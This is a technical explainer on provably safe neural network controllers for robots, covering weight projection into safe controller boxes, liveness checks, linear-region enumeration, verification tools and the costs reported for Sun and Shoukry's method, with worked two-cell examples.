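Let q be a safe cell and P a box in P_safe(q), and suppose the output weights of the cell's local network solve the linear program. Then the network is safe at q, meaning that from every state in the cell, the next state lies in a safe cell. If every safe cell has such a network, a trajectory that starts in any safe cell never enters an obstacle.

The last set of constraints puts every pair that the network uses in q into P, and every law in P leads from q only to safe cells. Any weights that satisfy the constraints are therefore safe, whatever the objective. Minimizing the change serves only to preserve what the network learned.

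*Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Sun and Shoukry, 2022) restates the result without mentioning safety. For any bounded polytope of states and any bounded polytope of pairs (K, b), the projection guarantees that the network uses only pairs from the given set. This ensures safety if the set comes from a safe family, but the same projection can also enforce other local behavior.

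Solutions of a linear program usually lie on the boundary of the allowed set, so a rounding error can leave a pair slightly outside the box. Shrinking the box by a small margin before projecting prevents this.

The linear program does not always have a solution, because it changes only the output layer. Suppose the network with a corner at 1.5 is used in cell A with a box that requires slopes between −0.5 and −0.3. To the left of the corner, the neuron is inactive and the slope is zero whatever the output weights are, so no projection can bring the network into the box. If a box contains pairs with K = 0, as both boxes in the two-cell example do, a solution always exists, because the program can set all output weights to zero and choose a suitable constant. For other boxes, a designer can include hidden neurons that are active throughout the cell. If there are as many of these neurons as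 state variables, and their weights are linearly independent, the output layer can produce any affine law, so a solution always exists.

### Projection in cell A

In the two-cell example, x' = x + u, and cell A is the interval [1, 2]. Its safe family consists of box P1, with slopes k from −0.5 to 0 and intercepts b from 0.7 to 1.2. Suppose that the local network is

u = w · max(x − 1.5, 0) + c

and that training has produced w = −0.4 and c = 0.9. The corner divides the cell into two linear regions:

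| Region | Slope k | Intercept b | After training | In P1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.5] | 0 | c | k = 0, b = 0.9 | yes |
| [1.5, 2] | w | c − 1.5w | k = −0.4, b = 1.5 | no |

On the right-hand region, the intercept exceeds its limit by 0.3. The projection has to lower c − 1.5w by that amount while keeping the other parameters within P1.

The vertices are 1, 1.5 and 2, where the hidden neuron outputs 0, 0 and 0.5. The bound on the change in output is largest at x = 2, where it equals 0.5|Δw| + |Δc|. Lowering the intercept by 0.3 through w alone requires Δw = 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.1. Using c alone would give a bound of 0.3 and lower c to 0.6, which is below its lower limit. Because any part of the reduction adds less to the bound when made through w, the linear program changes only w and returns w = −0.2 and c = 0.9. The intercept is then exactly 1.2. The output is unchanged up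 to x = 1.5, and from there the difference grows linearly to 0.1 at x = 2.

The exact objective gives a slightly different answer, w ≈ −0.229 and c ≈ 0.857. The intercept is again 1.2, but the output never changes by more than about 0.043. It falls by that amount on the left and rises by as much at x = 2, because the increase in w partly offsets the decrease in c. In this example, using the term-by-term bound instead of the exact objective more than doubles the largest change in the trained controller's output.

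Neither repair was needed for safety. Under the unprojected network, the next state is x + 0.9 in the left-hand region and 0.6x + 1.5 in the right-hand one, so every next state lies between 1.9 and 2.7, in cell A or B. After the projection to w = −0.2, the next states lie between 1.9 and 2.8, so the projected network gets slightly closer to the goal but is no safer.

The projection changed a safe network because it constrains the network's parameters rather than its outputs. It forbids a pair (K, b) outside the box in any linear region, even if the control inputs the pair produces there are harmless. For example, the law u = −0.4x + 1.5 would give large control inputs near x = 0, but the network uses it only between x = 1.5 and x = 2.

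The safety proof requires only that at each state x in the cell, the input equals Kx + b for some pair in P, and the pair may differ from state to state. For P1, the permitted inputs at x run from −0.5x + 0.7 to 1.2. The trained network produces inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, well within this range everywhere in A, so a test based on its outputs would have accepted it without any change.

Such a test would also fit into the linear program. If no state variable changes sign within the cell, the limits on the control input are affine in x, so it is enough to compare them with the network's output at the vertices, and the inequalities are still linear in Ŵ and ĉ. But the test doesn't limit the slope. A network whose parameters lie in P1 has a slope of magnitude at most 0.5, so an error of 0.01 in the measured state changes the control input by at most 0.005. A network that satisfies only the limits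 on the control input could swing from one limit to the other over a very short interval.

### Steering the training toward the box

A large projection can undo what the network has learned, and repeating training and projection may not help. If w = −0.4 minimizes the training loss in the example, each round of gradient descent moves w back toward that value and each projection returns it to −0.2. Sun and Shoukry therefore also bias the training toward the chosen box.

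In imitation learning, they require every training example (x, u) to satisfy u = Kx + b for some pair in P. Their expert in the simulations was a model predictive controller, which computes each input by optimizing a planned trajectory. The requirement removes examples that no law in the box could reproduce, but it checks each example separately. In cell A, the inputs 0.9 at x = 1.5 and 0.7 at x = 2 both pass, yet the line through both points has slope −0.4 and intercept 1.5, which lies outside P1. Filtering the data therefore makes a large projection less likely, but the projection is still needed.

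For reinforcement learning, the 2021 method gives a high reward to inputs that some law in P could produce. Sun and Shoukry later used a more specific reward,

reward = −α · (cost of the task) − λ · ‖u − κ(x)‖,

where κ is the affine law at the center of the box and the positive numbers α and λ set the balance between the two terms. They maximized it with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the controller changes in each update.

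This reward draws the network's outputs toward one particular law, which does not necessarily draw its parameters into the box. The center of P1 is the law u = −0.25x + 0.95, which gives 0.45 at x = 2. The unprojected network in the example gives 0.7 there and the projected one gives 0.8, so the penalty is larger for the network that belongs to the box. A high enough λ would overcome this effect, but it would also make the controller imitate the central law regardless of the task.

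The bias was apparently sufficient in the experiments. The 2021 simulations projected each local network only once, after training. The 2022 study did the same with 658 local networks of 6 hidden neurons, each trained for 800 episodes. Sun and Shoukry say that the projection usually changed the weights little and that the controllers performed well afterward. This is a general observation, though. They did not measure the changes, and all these networks were very small, so it is weak evidence about how much a single projection would disturb a larger network, which has more linear regions to bring into the box at once.

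### The cost of listing linear regions

The linear program is easy to solve once the regions are known, so listing them can be the harder part. With 4 neurons, listing them is trivial because there are only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of active and inactive neurons, and code can test each one by checking whether its inequalities have a common solution inside the cell.

For one hidden layer and a three-dimensional state, the maximum number of regions rises from 15 with 4 neurons to 42 with 6 and 349,633 with 128. Each region adds eight inequalities for the robot, so the 128-neuron layer could require almost 2.8 million. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) notes that a layer attains the maximum when its switching planes are in general position, which means roughly that there are no unusual coincidences among them. Counting only the regions within a single cell cannot increase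 the number, and usually reduces it considerably because many neurons do not switch there.

Sun and Shoukry exploit this by using local networks. A few hundred networks with up to 15 regions each together form a controller with thousands of regions, but each projection involves at most 15.

Sun and Shoukry note that the regions of a network with one hidden layer can be listed in polynomial time. This is consistent with the result of Stargalla and colleagues that counting the regions is intractable even for one hidden layer, because that result allows the number of state variables to grow with the problem. For a robot with three state variables, the number of regions grows only as the cube of the number of neurons, which is polynomial but soon becomes inconveniently large.

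Depth makes the problem harder in a more fundamental way. Stargalla and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region. With two or more hidden layers, even this question is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP.

These results describe the worst case, and practical tools have improved a great deal since 2022. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists the regions of deep ReLU networks to verify stability. The search starts in one region of the first layer and finds its facets, the flat pieces of its boundary. It crosses each facet by switching the corresponding neuron, uses a small linear program to check that the region on the other side is not empty, and continues from there. Each region of one layer then becomes the domain for a search in the next layer. These searches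 are independent, so they can run on many processor cores at once.

On a 64-core processor, the program listed 39,835 regions of a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons in 8 seconds, while two competing tools took about 350 and 1,212 seconds. It also listed 6.37 million regions of a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons in 940 seconds, while neither competitor finished within an hour. The advantage disappears on small networks, and a competitor was slightly faster on one with 734 regions.

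That last network also shows how pessimistic the worst-case formula can be. It has eight inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, and the formula allows more than four billion regions for the first layer alone.

Such a program suits weight projection because it outputs the vertices of each region as well as the inequalities that define it. Listing the regions of a layer with 128 neurons is therefore no longer a serious obstacle in itself. Small networks still have the advantage when the loop projects hundreds of networks, possibly several times each. The linear program for a large network would also have to satisfy all its constraints with a single output layer.

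### Other ways to build constraints into a network

Some methods for making networks satisfy hard constraints would avoid listing regions altogether. One approach is to force the network to have a single linear region wherever a constraint applies. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) builds on an earlier algorithm, POLICE, which shifts the neurons' offsets until each neuron is either active at all vertices of a chosen polytope or inactive at all of them. The network is then affine on the whole polytope, so it is enough to check a linear constraint at the vertices.

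POLICE handles only one polytope. If it is applied to several at once, it can make the network affine on their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Ataei and colleagues prevent this by assigning a different pattern of active neurons to each polytope. Finding the best patterns and weights together is NP-hard, so they choose the patterns with a simple rule, such as a majority vote among the vertices. They then solve a small optimization problem for each layer to find the smallest change in weights and offsets that enforces the patterns. Penalties in the training loss push the outputs at the vertices toward satisfying the constraints.

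For a local network, this would replace the list of regions with a single pair (K, b) per cell. But a network that is affine on its whole cell is no more expressive than that pair, so training could choose the pair directly, which is four numbers for the robot, without using a network. The method makes more sense for a large network that needs to be affine only in a few critical places.

Most recent methods constrain the output instead. They add a final layer that moves any forbidden output to an allowed one, with limits that may depend on the input. The layer in *Pinet* (2025) finds the nearest point in a convex set. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles constraints of the form A(x)y ≤ b(x), where x is the network's input and y its output. If the raw output violates a constraint, the layer computes, for every small subset of the constraints, a point where all constraints in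 that subset hold with equality. It discards points that violate any other constraint and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output. When several points would work, a second trained network influences the choice.

The result satisfies the constraints for every input, provided the constraints are compatible with one another. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with two iterative methods, DC3 and FSNet, which approach the allowed set gradually and may stop short of it. They also prove that the added layer does not reduce the network's ability to approximate functions that satisfy the constraints. One limitation is the number of subsets, which is 616,665 for ten outputs and twenty constraints.

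For a system with one input, the layer reduces to two clamps. In cell A it would compute

u = min(1.2, max(−0.5x + 0.7, Ψ(x))),

which keeps the input within the range that P1 permits at x. By the argument above, this is enough for the safety proof. It needs no list of regions and no linear program, it works for a network of any size, and it would have left the trained network in the example untouched. The clamp is also piecewise affine, so it could be written as a few additional ReLU neurons.

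The advantage of weight projection over an output clamp is that it limits the controller's slope and leaves the network's architecture unchanged. When a clamp is active, a small change in the raw output doesn't change the final output, so the gradient through the clamp is zero and the network learns nothing from that example. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) observes more generally that convergence is poorly understood when a constraint layer alters the output substantially. Sun and Shoukry compute their gradients on the network before the projection, so the constraint never blocks them, but those gradients don't account for how the projection will then change the weights.

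## Reaching the goal and joining the local networks

A controller can stay within the safe family at every step and never reach the goal. In the two-cell example, box P1 contains the law u = −0.5x + 0.7. In cell A this law gives x' = 0.5x + 0.7, so a state at x = 1.4 stays there forever. Every other state in A moves half the distance to 1.4 at each step. For example, from x = 2 the system moves to 1.7, then 1.55, then 1.475. This is consistent with the safety proof, because the state never touches the obstacle.

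The state can also get stuck cycling between two cells. With u = 0.9 in A and u = −0.5x + 0.2 in B, the state moves from 1.3 to 2.2 and back to 1.3. The safe family permits both laws, and u = 0.9 works well in A as long as the network in B keeps moving the state to the right. Liveness therefore depends on the combination of local networks, while safety can be checked one cell at a time.

Sun and Shoukry deal with liveness in two stages. Before training, they choose the safe box for each cell that seems most likely to lead to progress. After training, they test whether each network makes that progress.

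### The distance to the goal

The safety proof needs to know where the system might go from a cell. To plan a route, it is more useful to know which states can get to a given cell. For a cell q' and a controller box P, the predecessor set is

Pre(q', P) = { x : f(x, Kx + b) is in q' for some (K, b) in P }.

The predecessor graph has an arrow from q to q' if part of q lies in Pre(q', P) for some box P in P_safe(q). A backward search from the goal gives each cell it reaches a distance to the goal. The goal has distance 0, cells with an arrow to it have distance 1, cells with an arrow to one of those have distance 2, and so on. If the search never reaches a cell, no sequence of laws from the safe family can bring the system from that cell to the goal.

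The goal starts at x = 3. In cell A, the law in P1 that moves the state furthest is u = 1.2, which reaches the goal in one step from the part of A in [1.8, 2], so A has distance 1. In cell B, the law in P2 that moves the state furthest is u = 0.7, which reaches the goal in one step from [2.3, 3], so B also has distance 1.

When the safe family contains several boxes, Sun and Shoukry pick the one that lets the largest volume of the cell move closer to the goal. Cell A has only P1, but a designer could split P1 at b = 0.95 into two safe halves. The rule would then select the half with the larger intercepts, because it can reach the goal from [1.8, 2], while the other half cannot reach it from anywhere in A.

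This volume is a best-case measure because it counts a state if any law in the box works for it. Different states may need different laws, so a box can score well even if no single network would do well on the whole cell. This is acceptable because the rule only decides where to train, and every candidate box is safe.

The usual way to solve a reach-avoid problem on a finite model is stricter. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) describes it as iteratively computing the winning states, from which a controller can fulfill the specification. The computation starts with the set of goal cells and adds another cell only if, under some input, all its possible successors are already in the set.

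With controller boxes in place of inputs, this strict search ends immediately in the two-cell example because neither cell qualifies. Box P1 can take A to the goal, but also to B or back to A, and box P2 can take B to A or back to B. The search's guarantee would therefore cover no starting cells. The distance used by Sun and Shoukry labels both cells, but it guarantees nothing until someone has checked the trained networks.

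### A condition on each trained network

The liveness theorem relies on a local condition that the trained network takes the system from every state in a cell to a cell closer to the goal. If all cells on the way satisfy this condition, a trajectory that starts at distance d reaches the goal within d steps, because the distance is a whole number that falls at every step. For a time limit T, the guarantee therefore covers the cells at distance at most T.

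Checking the condition is similar to computing the successor sets earlier, except that the control law is now known. For each linear region of a local network, a program over-approximates the set of next states under that region's pair (K, b) and finds which cells the resulting set intersects.

The check has to come after training because a controller box contains both useful and useless laws. P1 includes u = 0.9, which leaves cell A within two steps, and also the law that gets stuck at 1.4. Weight projection brings a network into P1 but does not steer it toward either law. Keeping only boxes in which every law makes progress would remove the need for the later check, but the strict search already does this.

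If a cell fails, Sun and Shoukry retrain only that cell's network. They can do this because the distances come from the graph, not the weights, so changing one cell's network cannot invalidate the result for another. Retraining also preserves safety if it ends with a projection, but it may not succeed.

Retraining cannot succeed in the two-cell example, so a program that kept retraining the failing cells would never finish. Since A has distance 1, the condition requires every state in A to reach the goal in one step. From a state just above x = 1, no law in P1 can take the system past about 2.2. Even with the strongest law, the states below 1.8, which make up four fifths of the cell, fall short. The part of B below 2.3 has the same problem.

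The best-placed states in a cell determine its distance, but the condition applies to every state in the cell. The boundary of the set of states that can reach the goal in one step will usually cut through some cells, and each of these cells gets distance 1 because some of its states can reach the goal in one step. Smaller cells reduce the volume of states that fail the condition, but they eliminate it only if the boundary follows the grid lines.

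### Looking several steps ahead

There is nothing wrong with the example itself. With u = 0.9 in A and u = 0.6 in B, both of which the safe family allows, the system reaches the goal from everywhere in the two cells within three steps. To prove this for A, it is enough to follow the whole cell at once:

- After one step, the states fill the interval from 1.9 to 2.9. Some are still in A and the rest are in B.
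- After two steps, they lie between 2.6 and 3.5. Those at 3 or beyond have arrived.
- After three steps, the remaining ones lie between 3.2 and 3.6, inside the goal.

States that start in B need at most two steps. The projected network from the earlier example, with w = −0.2 and c = 0.9, also passes this test when B uses u = 0.6. From just above x = 1, it moves the system to about 1.9, then 2.72, then 3.32. The local condition is sufficient for liveness but not necessary, so a controller that fails it may still be worth checking over multiple steps.

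A less demanding option is to prove that the system cannot stay in a cell forever. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that spurious transitions are particularly harmful for liveness specifications. If the finite model has an arrow from a cell back to itself, it contains a path that never leaves the cell, even if the real system must leave. The guide recommends removing such self-loops by certifying that the system leaves the cell in finite time.

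In the example, the law u = 0.9 moves the state out of A within two steps, and only into B. The law u = 0.6 moves it out of B within two steps, and only into the goal. The state therefore reaches the goal in at most four steps. The true maximum is three, but because the argument treats each cell separately, one network can be retrained without checking the others again.

The certificate requires almost no extra work for the wheeled robot. Each cell spans a heading range of 45 degrees, and the robot always drives at speed v. As long as its heading stays in that range, it advances by at least 0.1 v cos 22.5°, or about 0.092 v, along the middle direction at each step. It must therefore leave every cell eventually, whatever the controller does. The robot could still drive in circles through several cells, and checking individual cells cannot exclude this without some measure of progress between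 cells.

Research on stability has run into the same trade-off. A Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at a target state, where it is zero, and it decreases at every step of the closed loop. It is the continuous counterpart of the distance to the goal. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, argue that this step-by-step decrease is hard to achieve for a trained controller, and they replace it with

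(1/M) · [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x),

where x₁, …, x_M are the next M states and σ₁, …, σ_M are non-negative weights that average at least 1. The function may rise for a while as long as this weighted average falls.

With controllers and certificates trained together, the certified region for an inverted pendulum grew from 42.87 with M = 1 to 76.68 with M = 2 and 89.59 with M = 3. The gain was much smaller for a simulated quadrotor, from 103.26 to 113.53. Verification took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states instead of one. Trajectories may also temporarily leave the certified region. This would matter less for a controller from a safe family, because its safety is proved separately.

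### Verifying from both ends

Checking many steps is harder for a real robot than for the example, because the set computed at each step is an over-approximation and the excess accumulates. After enough steps, the set may be too large to fit inside the goal even though every true trajectory reaches the goal. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) shorten the forward computation by also working backward from the goal and the unsafe region.

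With disturbances, a target has two kinds of backward set. The must-reach set contains the states from which the system ends up in the target under every possible disturbance, and the may-reach set contains the states from which it does so under at least one. If the controller applies u = 0.6 in cell B and a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts in either direction, the one-step must-reach set of the goal within B is [2.5, 3] and the may-reach set is [2.3, 3]. From x = 2.4, the next state could be anywhere between 2.9 and 3.1, so the system may or may not reach the goal in that step.

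To prove that the system reaches the goal, FABRIC computes a forward set for the first part of the time limit and the goal's must-reach set for the rest. The proof succeeds if the forward set lies inside the must-reach set. To prove avoidance, FABRIC checks that no forward set intersects the unsafe region and that the last one also doesn't intersect the region's may-reach sets. The approximations must be cautious, so FABRIC overestimates the forward and may-reach sets and underestimates the must-reach sets.

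In the two-cell example without disturbances, one backward step from the goal gives the backward set [2.4, 3] within B. After two forward steps from A, the only states that have not yet reached the goal are between 2.6 and 3. That interval lies inside the backward set, which completes the proof.

For the may-reach sets, Akinwande and colleagues encode the network and piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which neurons are active. Minimizing and maximizing each state variable gives a box that contains every predecessor. They then repeat the calculation, searching only within that box, which tightens the bounds. On an aircraft benchmark with six state variables, this refinement reduced the volume of the box by a factor of about 200.

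Must-reach sets require a different approach because a box that is too large would invalidate the proof. In the best-performing variant, the program samples points from the outer box, keeps those whose successors lie in the target, and fits a box inside the convex hull of these points. It then checks this candidate box with a forward computation. If the check fails, the program continues searching inside the candidate box.

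The tests used three benchmark systems. The controllers were trained to imitate a model predictive controller, the same kind of expert that Sun and Shoukry used. The table gives the times for the largest controller of each system. A single forward run proves both reaching and avoiding, whereas FABRIC needs separate runs for them.

| System | Controller's hidden layers | Steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
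|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated cart | 3 layers of 200 neurons | 20 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Car | 1 layer of 1,000 neurons | 50 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 3 layers of 128 neurons | 10 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

On the car, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster than forward analysis, even with both runs counted. On the aircraft, the two runs together took about twice as long as forward analysis, and on the cart the extra work was not worthwhile. A controller from a safe family would need only the reach run. That run was between 4.4 and 7.6 times faster than forward analysis for the three car controllers, but slower in every case for the aircraft.

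The starting sets in these tests are very small. The workspace is 24 wide, and the car starts in a square 0.05 wide, with its heading and speed each known to within 0.01. Covering the workspace would take 230,400 such squares for each narrow range of headings and speeds. These proofs cover one planned maneuver, and extending them to most of a state space would take a lot of computation.

Forward analysis has become faster since then. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a verifier that splits a problem into subproblems and bounds them in parallel on graphics processors. It solved 10 of the 12 instances in a 2025 competition suite, more than any of the five tools it was compared with. The specification holds on eight of the instances, and CLIPPER proved six of these. On the competition's car benchmark, CLIPPER took 79 seconds. The forward method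 used as FABRIC's baseline took 3,941 seconds, and CORA, an established tool, took 13. CLIPPER's results were inconclusive on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and on a spacecraft docking task, which does not mean that those controllers are bad.

None of these tests involved a controller assembled from hundreds of local networks. FABRIC assumes a single ReLU network, which is continuous, but the assembled controller is discontinuous. A verifier would have to cut each set along the cell boundaries and apply the right local network to each piece, as in the calculation for A and B above. Each piece should be easy to analyze because the local networks are tiny, but a set that spreads over many cells would produce many pieces.

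### Joining the local networks

Sun and Shoukry combine the local networks into one controller with membership gates. The gate of a cell outputs 1 if the state is in the cell and 0 otherwise, and the controller is

Ψ(x) = Σ_q g_q(x) · Ψ_q(x),

where Ψ_q is the local network of cell q and g_q is its gate. If the cell extends from l_i to h_i in each dimension i, the gate is a product of step functions:

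g_q(x) = Π_i step(x_i − l_i) · step(h_i − x_i), with step(z) = 1 for z ≥ 0 and step(z) = 0 for z < 0.

For the wheeled robot, each gate multiplies six step functions. The grid fixes their parameters, and training never changes them. A local network therefore has no influence outside its own cell, which allows the safety theorem to treat each cell separately. A program on the robot can look up the current cell and run only that cell's network, without evaluating hundreds of gates.

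The assembled controller is not a ReLU network because it uses step functions and products, and its output can jump when the state crosses a boundary. For example, with u = 0.9 in A and u = 0.6 in B, the input drops by 0.3 at x = 2. The safety proof still holds with such jumps, but they can cause abrupt steering on a physical robot.

A designer could smooth a jump by blending the two networks near the boundary. This is safe if both networks use the same controller box and that box is in the safe family of both cells, because a weighted average of two pairs from a box is another pair in the box. Blending would not be justified in the two-cell example, because A has only P1 and B has only P2.

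There is also a small error in the formula. The gates define closed cells, which include their boundaries, so on a shared face two gates equal 1 and the controller adds both networks' outputs. The sum may not correspond to any law in the safe family. At x = 2, the permitted law u = −0.5x + 0.7 for A gives −0.3, and the permitted law u = −0.5x + 0.2 for B gives −0.8. Either would be safe alone, taking the system to 1.7 or 1.2, but their sum of −1.1 takes it to 0.9, inside the obstacle.

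The theorem covers every state, including those exactly on a face. A randomly chosen state almost never lies on one, but people tend to choose round numbers. If the eight heading intervals start at zero, a robot that starts with a heading of 0 or 90 degrees is on a face. At a corner of a three-dimensional grid, the outputs of eight local networks could add up.

The problem can be solved by making the cells half-open. Replacing step(h_i − x_i) with 1 − step(x_i − h_i) assigns each cell's upper boundary to the next cell, so exactly one gate is active at any state inside the grid. The rest of the method can stay the same because the successor sets already include the boundaries of both cells, so the safety proof holds whichever of the two safe cells contains the shared face.

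### Trials on simulated and real robots

Sun and Shoukry tested the complete procedure on the wheeled robot in two simulated workspaces with different obstacle layouts. Each local network had 4 neurons. In the trajectories they plotted, the robot reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

The networks trained by standard imitation learning collided from some starting states that the controllers built from local networks handled safely. A lack of capacity does not explain the difference. The largest standard network has 33,665 weights and offsets, while a local network for the robot has 21, so even 904 local networks have fewer than 19,000 in total.

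In this comparison, however, the safe controllers differ from the standard ones both in their projected weights and in their division into local networks. The division alone could make it easier to fit the expert near obstacles. Training the same local networks without the projection would separate the two effects. Any claim about how much the projection improves safety in practice depends on that experiment, although the theorem does not.

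For the physical trial, Sun and Shoukry used PiCar, a small robotic car, and trained its local networks with proximal policy optimization instead of imitation learning. This shows that the projection works with a different training algorithm, as the theory predicts. The trial covered only safety, so it provides no evidence that the car would reach a goal.

In a simulation without disturbances, the starting state determines the whole trajectory, so a plotted run that reaches the goal shows that the controller succeeds from that starting state, apart from rounding errors. It may be weak evidence about other starting states. For example, if a controller uses u = 0.6 in cell B and u = −0.5x + 0.7 in cell A, every run from B reaches the goal within two steps, but every run from A creeps toward 1.4 and never reaches the goal. A plot with starting states only in B would not show the failures in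 A.

A failed trajectory is more informative than a successful one, because a single failure is enough to disprove a claim about all starting states. Akinwande and colleagues use sampled trajectories this way to find benchmark specifications that do not hold before they evaluate verifiers on them.

To estimate a success rate, an experimenter has to choose the starting states at random. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) derives its confidence intervals for test conditions drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and trajectories selected for a figure do not meet that requirement. Even with random starting states, a few runs give an imprecise estimate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95% confidence interval that extends down to a success rate of 83.2%. By the same formula,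 the interval for five successes in five trials extends down to just under 48%. The survey adds that trials on a real robot may be correlated, for example because they share a setup or an operator, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

The safety proof assumes but cannot check that the disturbance on the physical car stays within its bound. The car's recorded trajectories can test this assumption, because the measured next state can be compared with the model's prediction at each time step. A run of a few hundred steps could therefore provide a few hundred tests of the bound, concentrated on the states and speeds that the car visited.

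## Cost, conservatism and coverage

The safety proof covers every state in a safe cell and no others. Its value therefore depends on its coverage, the part of the state space from which the guarantee holds. Coverage is limited by conservatism, the rejection of safe controllers or starting states. Smaller cells and controller boxes reduce conservatism, but each additional cell or box adds successor sets to compute, and each new safe cell may need its own local network.

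### How the method rejects safe controllers and states

The method can reject something safe for three reasons. The computed successor sets may be larger than the true ones, one bad state in a cell disqualifies a controller box for the whole cell, and one bad law in a box disqualifies the whole box.

In the two-cell example, the successor sets are exact and the safe family tolerates a model error of just under 0.2. A tool that made the sets 0.15 too wide at each end would leave less than 0.05 of that tolerance for real disturbances. If the sets were 0.2 too wide at each end, each cell's only safe box would appear to reach the obstacle, and coverage would fall to zero.

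For the wheeled robot, box-shaped successor sets unavoidably include some points the robot can't reach. With v = 1 and a heading between 0 and 45 degrees, one step moves the robot by 0.071 to 0.1 in the first coordinate and by 0 to 0.071 in the second. The far corner of that box is 0.122 from the starting point, although the robot always travels exactly 0.1. Narrower heading intervals reduce this excess.

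In cell A, box P2 fails only because of states near the obstacle. From a state x, the lowest next state under P2 is 0.5x + 0.2, which is above 1 whenever x is above 1.6, so P2 would be acceptable in the upper 40% of the cell. Cutting A in half is not enough, because states in [1.5, 2] can still lead to 0.95. Halving the upper part again gives [1.75, 2], whose successors under P2 are [1.075, 2.7], so P2 belongs to the safe family there.

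Cutting the range of k in P2 into four, instead of cutting the cell A, gives the same interval, [1.075, 2.7], for the laws with k in [−0.125, 0]. A quarter of P2 can then be used throughout A. The true proportion of acceptable laws is much higher, because 82% of P2 satisfies b ≥ −k, which is enough to keep all of A away from the obstacle. Cutting the range of b into four as well would make ten of the sixteen pieces usable.

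None of these cuts adds coverage, because A and B were already safe. They only give training more laws to choose from, and the new laws are not very useful here. The largest input in P2 is 0.7, which cannot take the system from A to the goal in one step, so Sun and Shoukry's selection rule would still pick P1. If P1 is not available, the same cut of P2 does add coverage. Both cells are unsafe with only the uncut P2, but the piece with k in [−0.125, 0] makes A safe, and B can then use all of P2.

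Boxes that are too large can eliminate coverage. Merging P1 and P2 gives one box with b in [0.2, 1.2]. With this box, the successors of A are [0.7, 3.2], which meets the obstacle, and those of B are [1.2, 4.2], which extends past 4, so the first pass marks both cells as unsafe. Shrinking the cells by any amount would not help, because the merged box contains the law u = −0.5x + 0.2, which drives the state into the obstacle within three steps from anywhere in A or B.

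Large cells can similarly reduce coverage even when there is no uncertainty about the law. Suppose the only available law is u = 0.5x − 0.7, so that x' = 1.5x − 0.7. States above 1.4 move right toward the goal, states below it move left into the obstacle, and 1.4 stays put. The safe states make up 80% of the two cells. The method accepts B but rejects A, whose successors are [0.8, 2.3], so coverage is 50%. Halving all cells recovers [1.5, 2] and raises coverage to 75%. The next two halvings add nothing, since the cells just below 1.5 can still lead to rejected ones. The fourth recovers [1.4375, 1.5], raising coverage to 78% with 32 cells.

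Refinement never reduces coverage as long as the successor set of each new piece lies inside that of the original. But coverage can stay the same for several rounds, so one round without improvement does not show that the remaining states are unsafe.

### What the 2021 experiments cost

Sun and Shoukry measured the computing time on one processor core for both robot workspaces, with different numbers of cells and controller boxes. The table shows some of their results. The safe cells are those from which the predecessor graph also has a path to the goal.

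| Workspace | Cells | Boxes | Safe cells | Successor sets | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 552 | 160 | 400 | 52.6 s | 82.3 s |
| 1 | 552 | 320 | 400 | 107.5 s | 160.3 s |
| 1 | 552 | 640 | 400 | 223.1 s | 329.6 s |
| 1 | 1,104 | 160 | 800 | 108.2 s | 333.0 s |
| 1 | 1,104 | 640 | 800 | 451.5 s | 1,297.4 s |
| 2 | 904 | 160 | 632 | 88.1 s | 159.1 s |
| 2 | 1,808 | 160 | 1,264 | 202.1 s | 634.6 s |

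Once the graph existed, working backward from the obstacles took less than a second, and choosing a box for each cell took a few seconds.

Sun and Shoukry conclude that the time grows linearly with the number of cells and the number of boxes. Their figures support this for the boxes. For the cells, they support it for the time spent on the successor sets, but not for the time spent on the graph. With 160 boxes, doubling the cells from 552 to 1,104 roughly quadrupled the time for the graph, from 82.3 to 333.0 seconds, and the ratio was nearly the same in the second workspace. This is probably because the program compares every successor set with every cell, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cells. On that basis there are about 49 million comparisons for 552 cells and 195 million for 1,104, and both times work out at 1.7 microseconds per comparison.

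Better code could avoid most of this. On a rectangular grid, the corners of a successor box determine which cells it meets, so the program would only have to store the first and last cell in each dimension. For example, if the cells are 0.25 wide and start at zero, a box from 0.6 to 1.3 meets the third to the sixth. Computing the successor sets is harder to avoid, because each combination of a cell and a box needs its own calculation.

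The number of safe cells in the first workspace stayed at 400 of 552 when the number of boxes rose from 160 to 640, though the extra boxes may have given training more freedom. A plausible reason coverage did not grow is that steering acts with a delay, so a cell whose next positions touch a wall is unsafe whichever box is used.

The effect of smaller cells is less clear. The safe share stayed at 72% when the number of cells doubled. The simplest way to double the number of cells in a three-dimensional grid is to halve their size in one dimension, and the published figures do not show which dimension this was. If it was the heading, the cells next to the walls stayed as wide as before, and the test gives little evidence about the effect of dividing positions more finely. It is also unclear how many of the rejected cells contain states from which some controller would succeed. Sun and Shoukry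 describe their set of starting states as suboptimal by some amount ε, but omit the calculation of ε for lack of space.

With 160 boxes, verification (building and searching the finite model) took only about 15% of the total time in each workspace. Collecting the expert's data took 367 seconds for the first workspace and 601 for the second, and training and projecting the local networks took 463 and 695 seconds.

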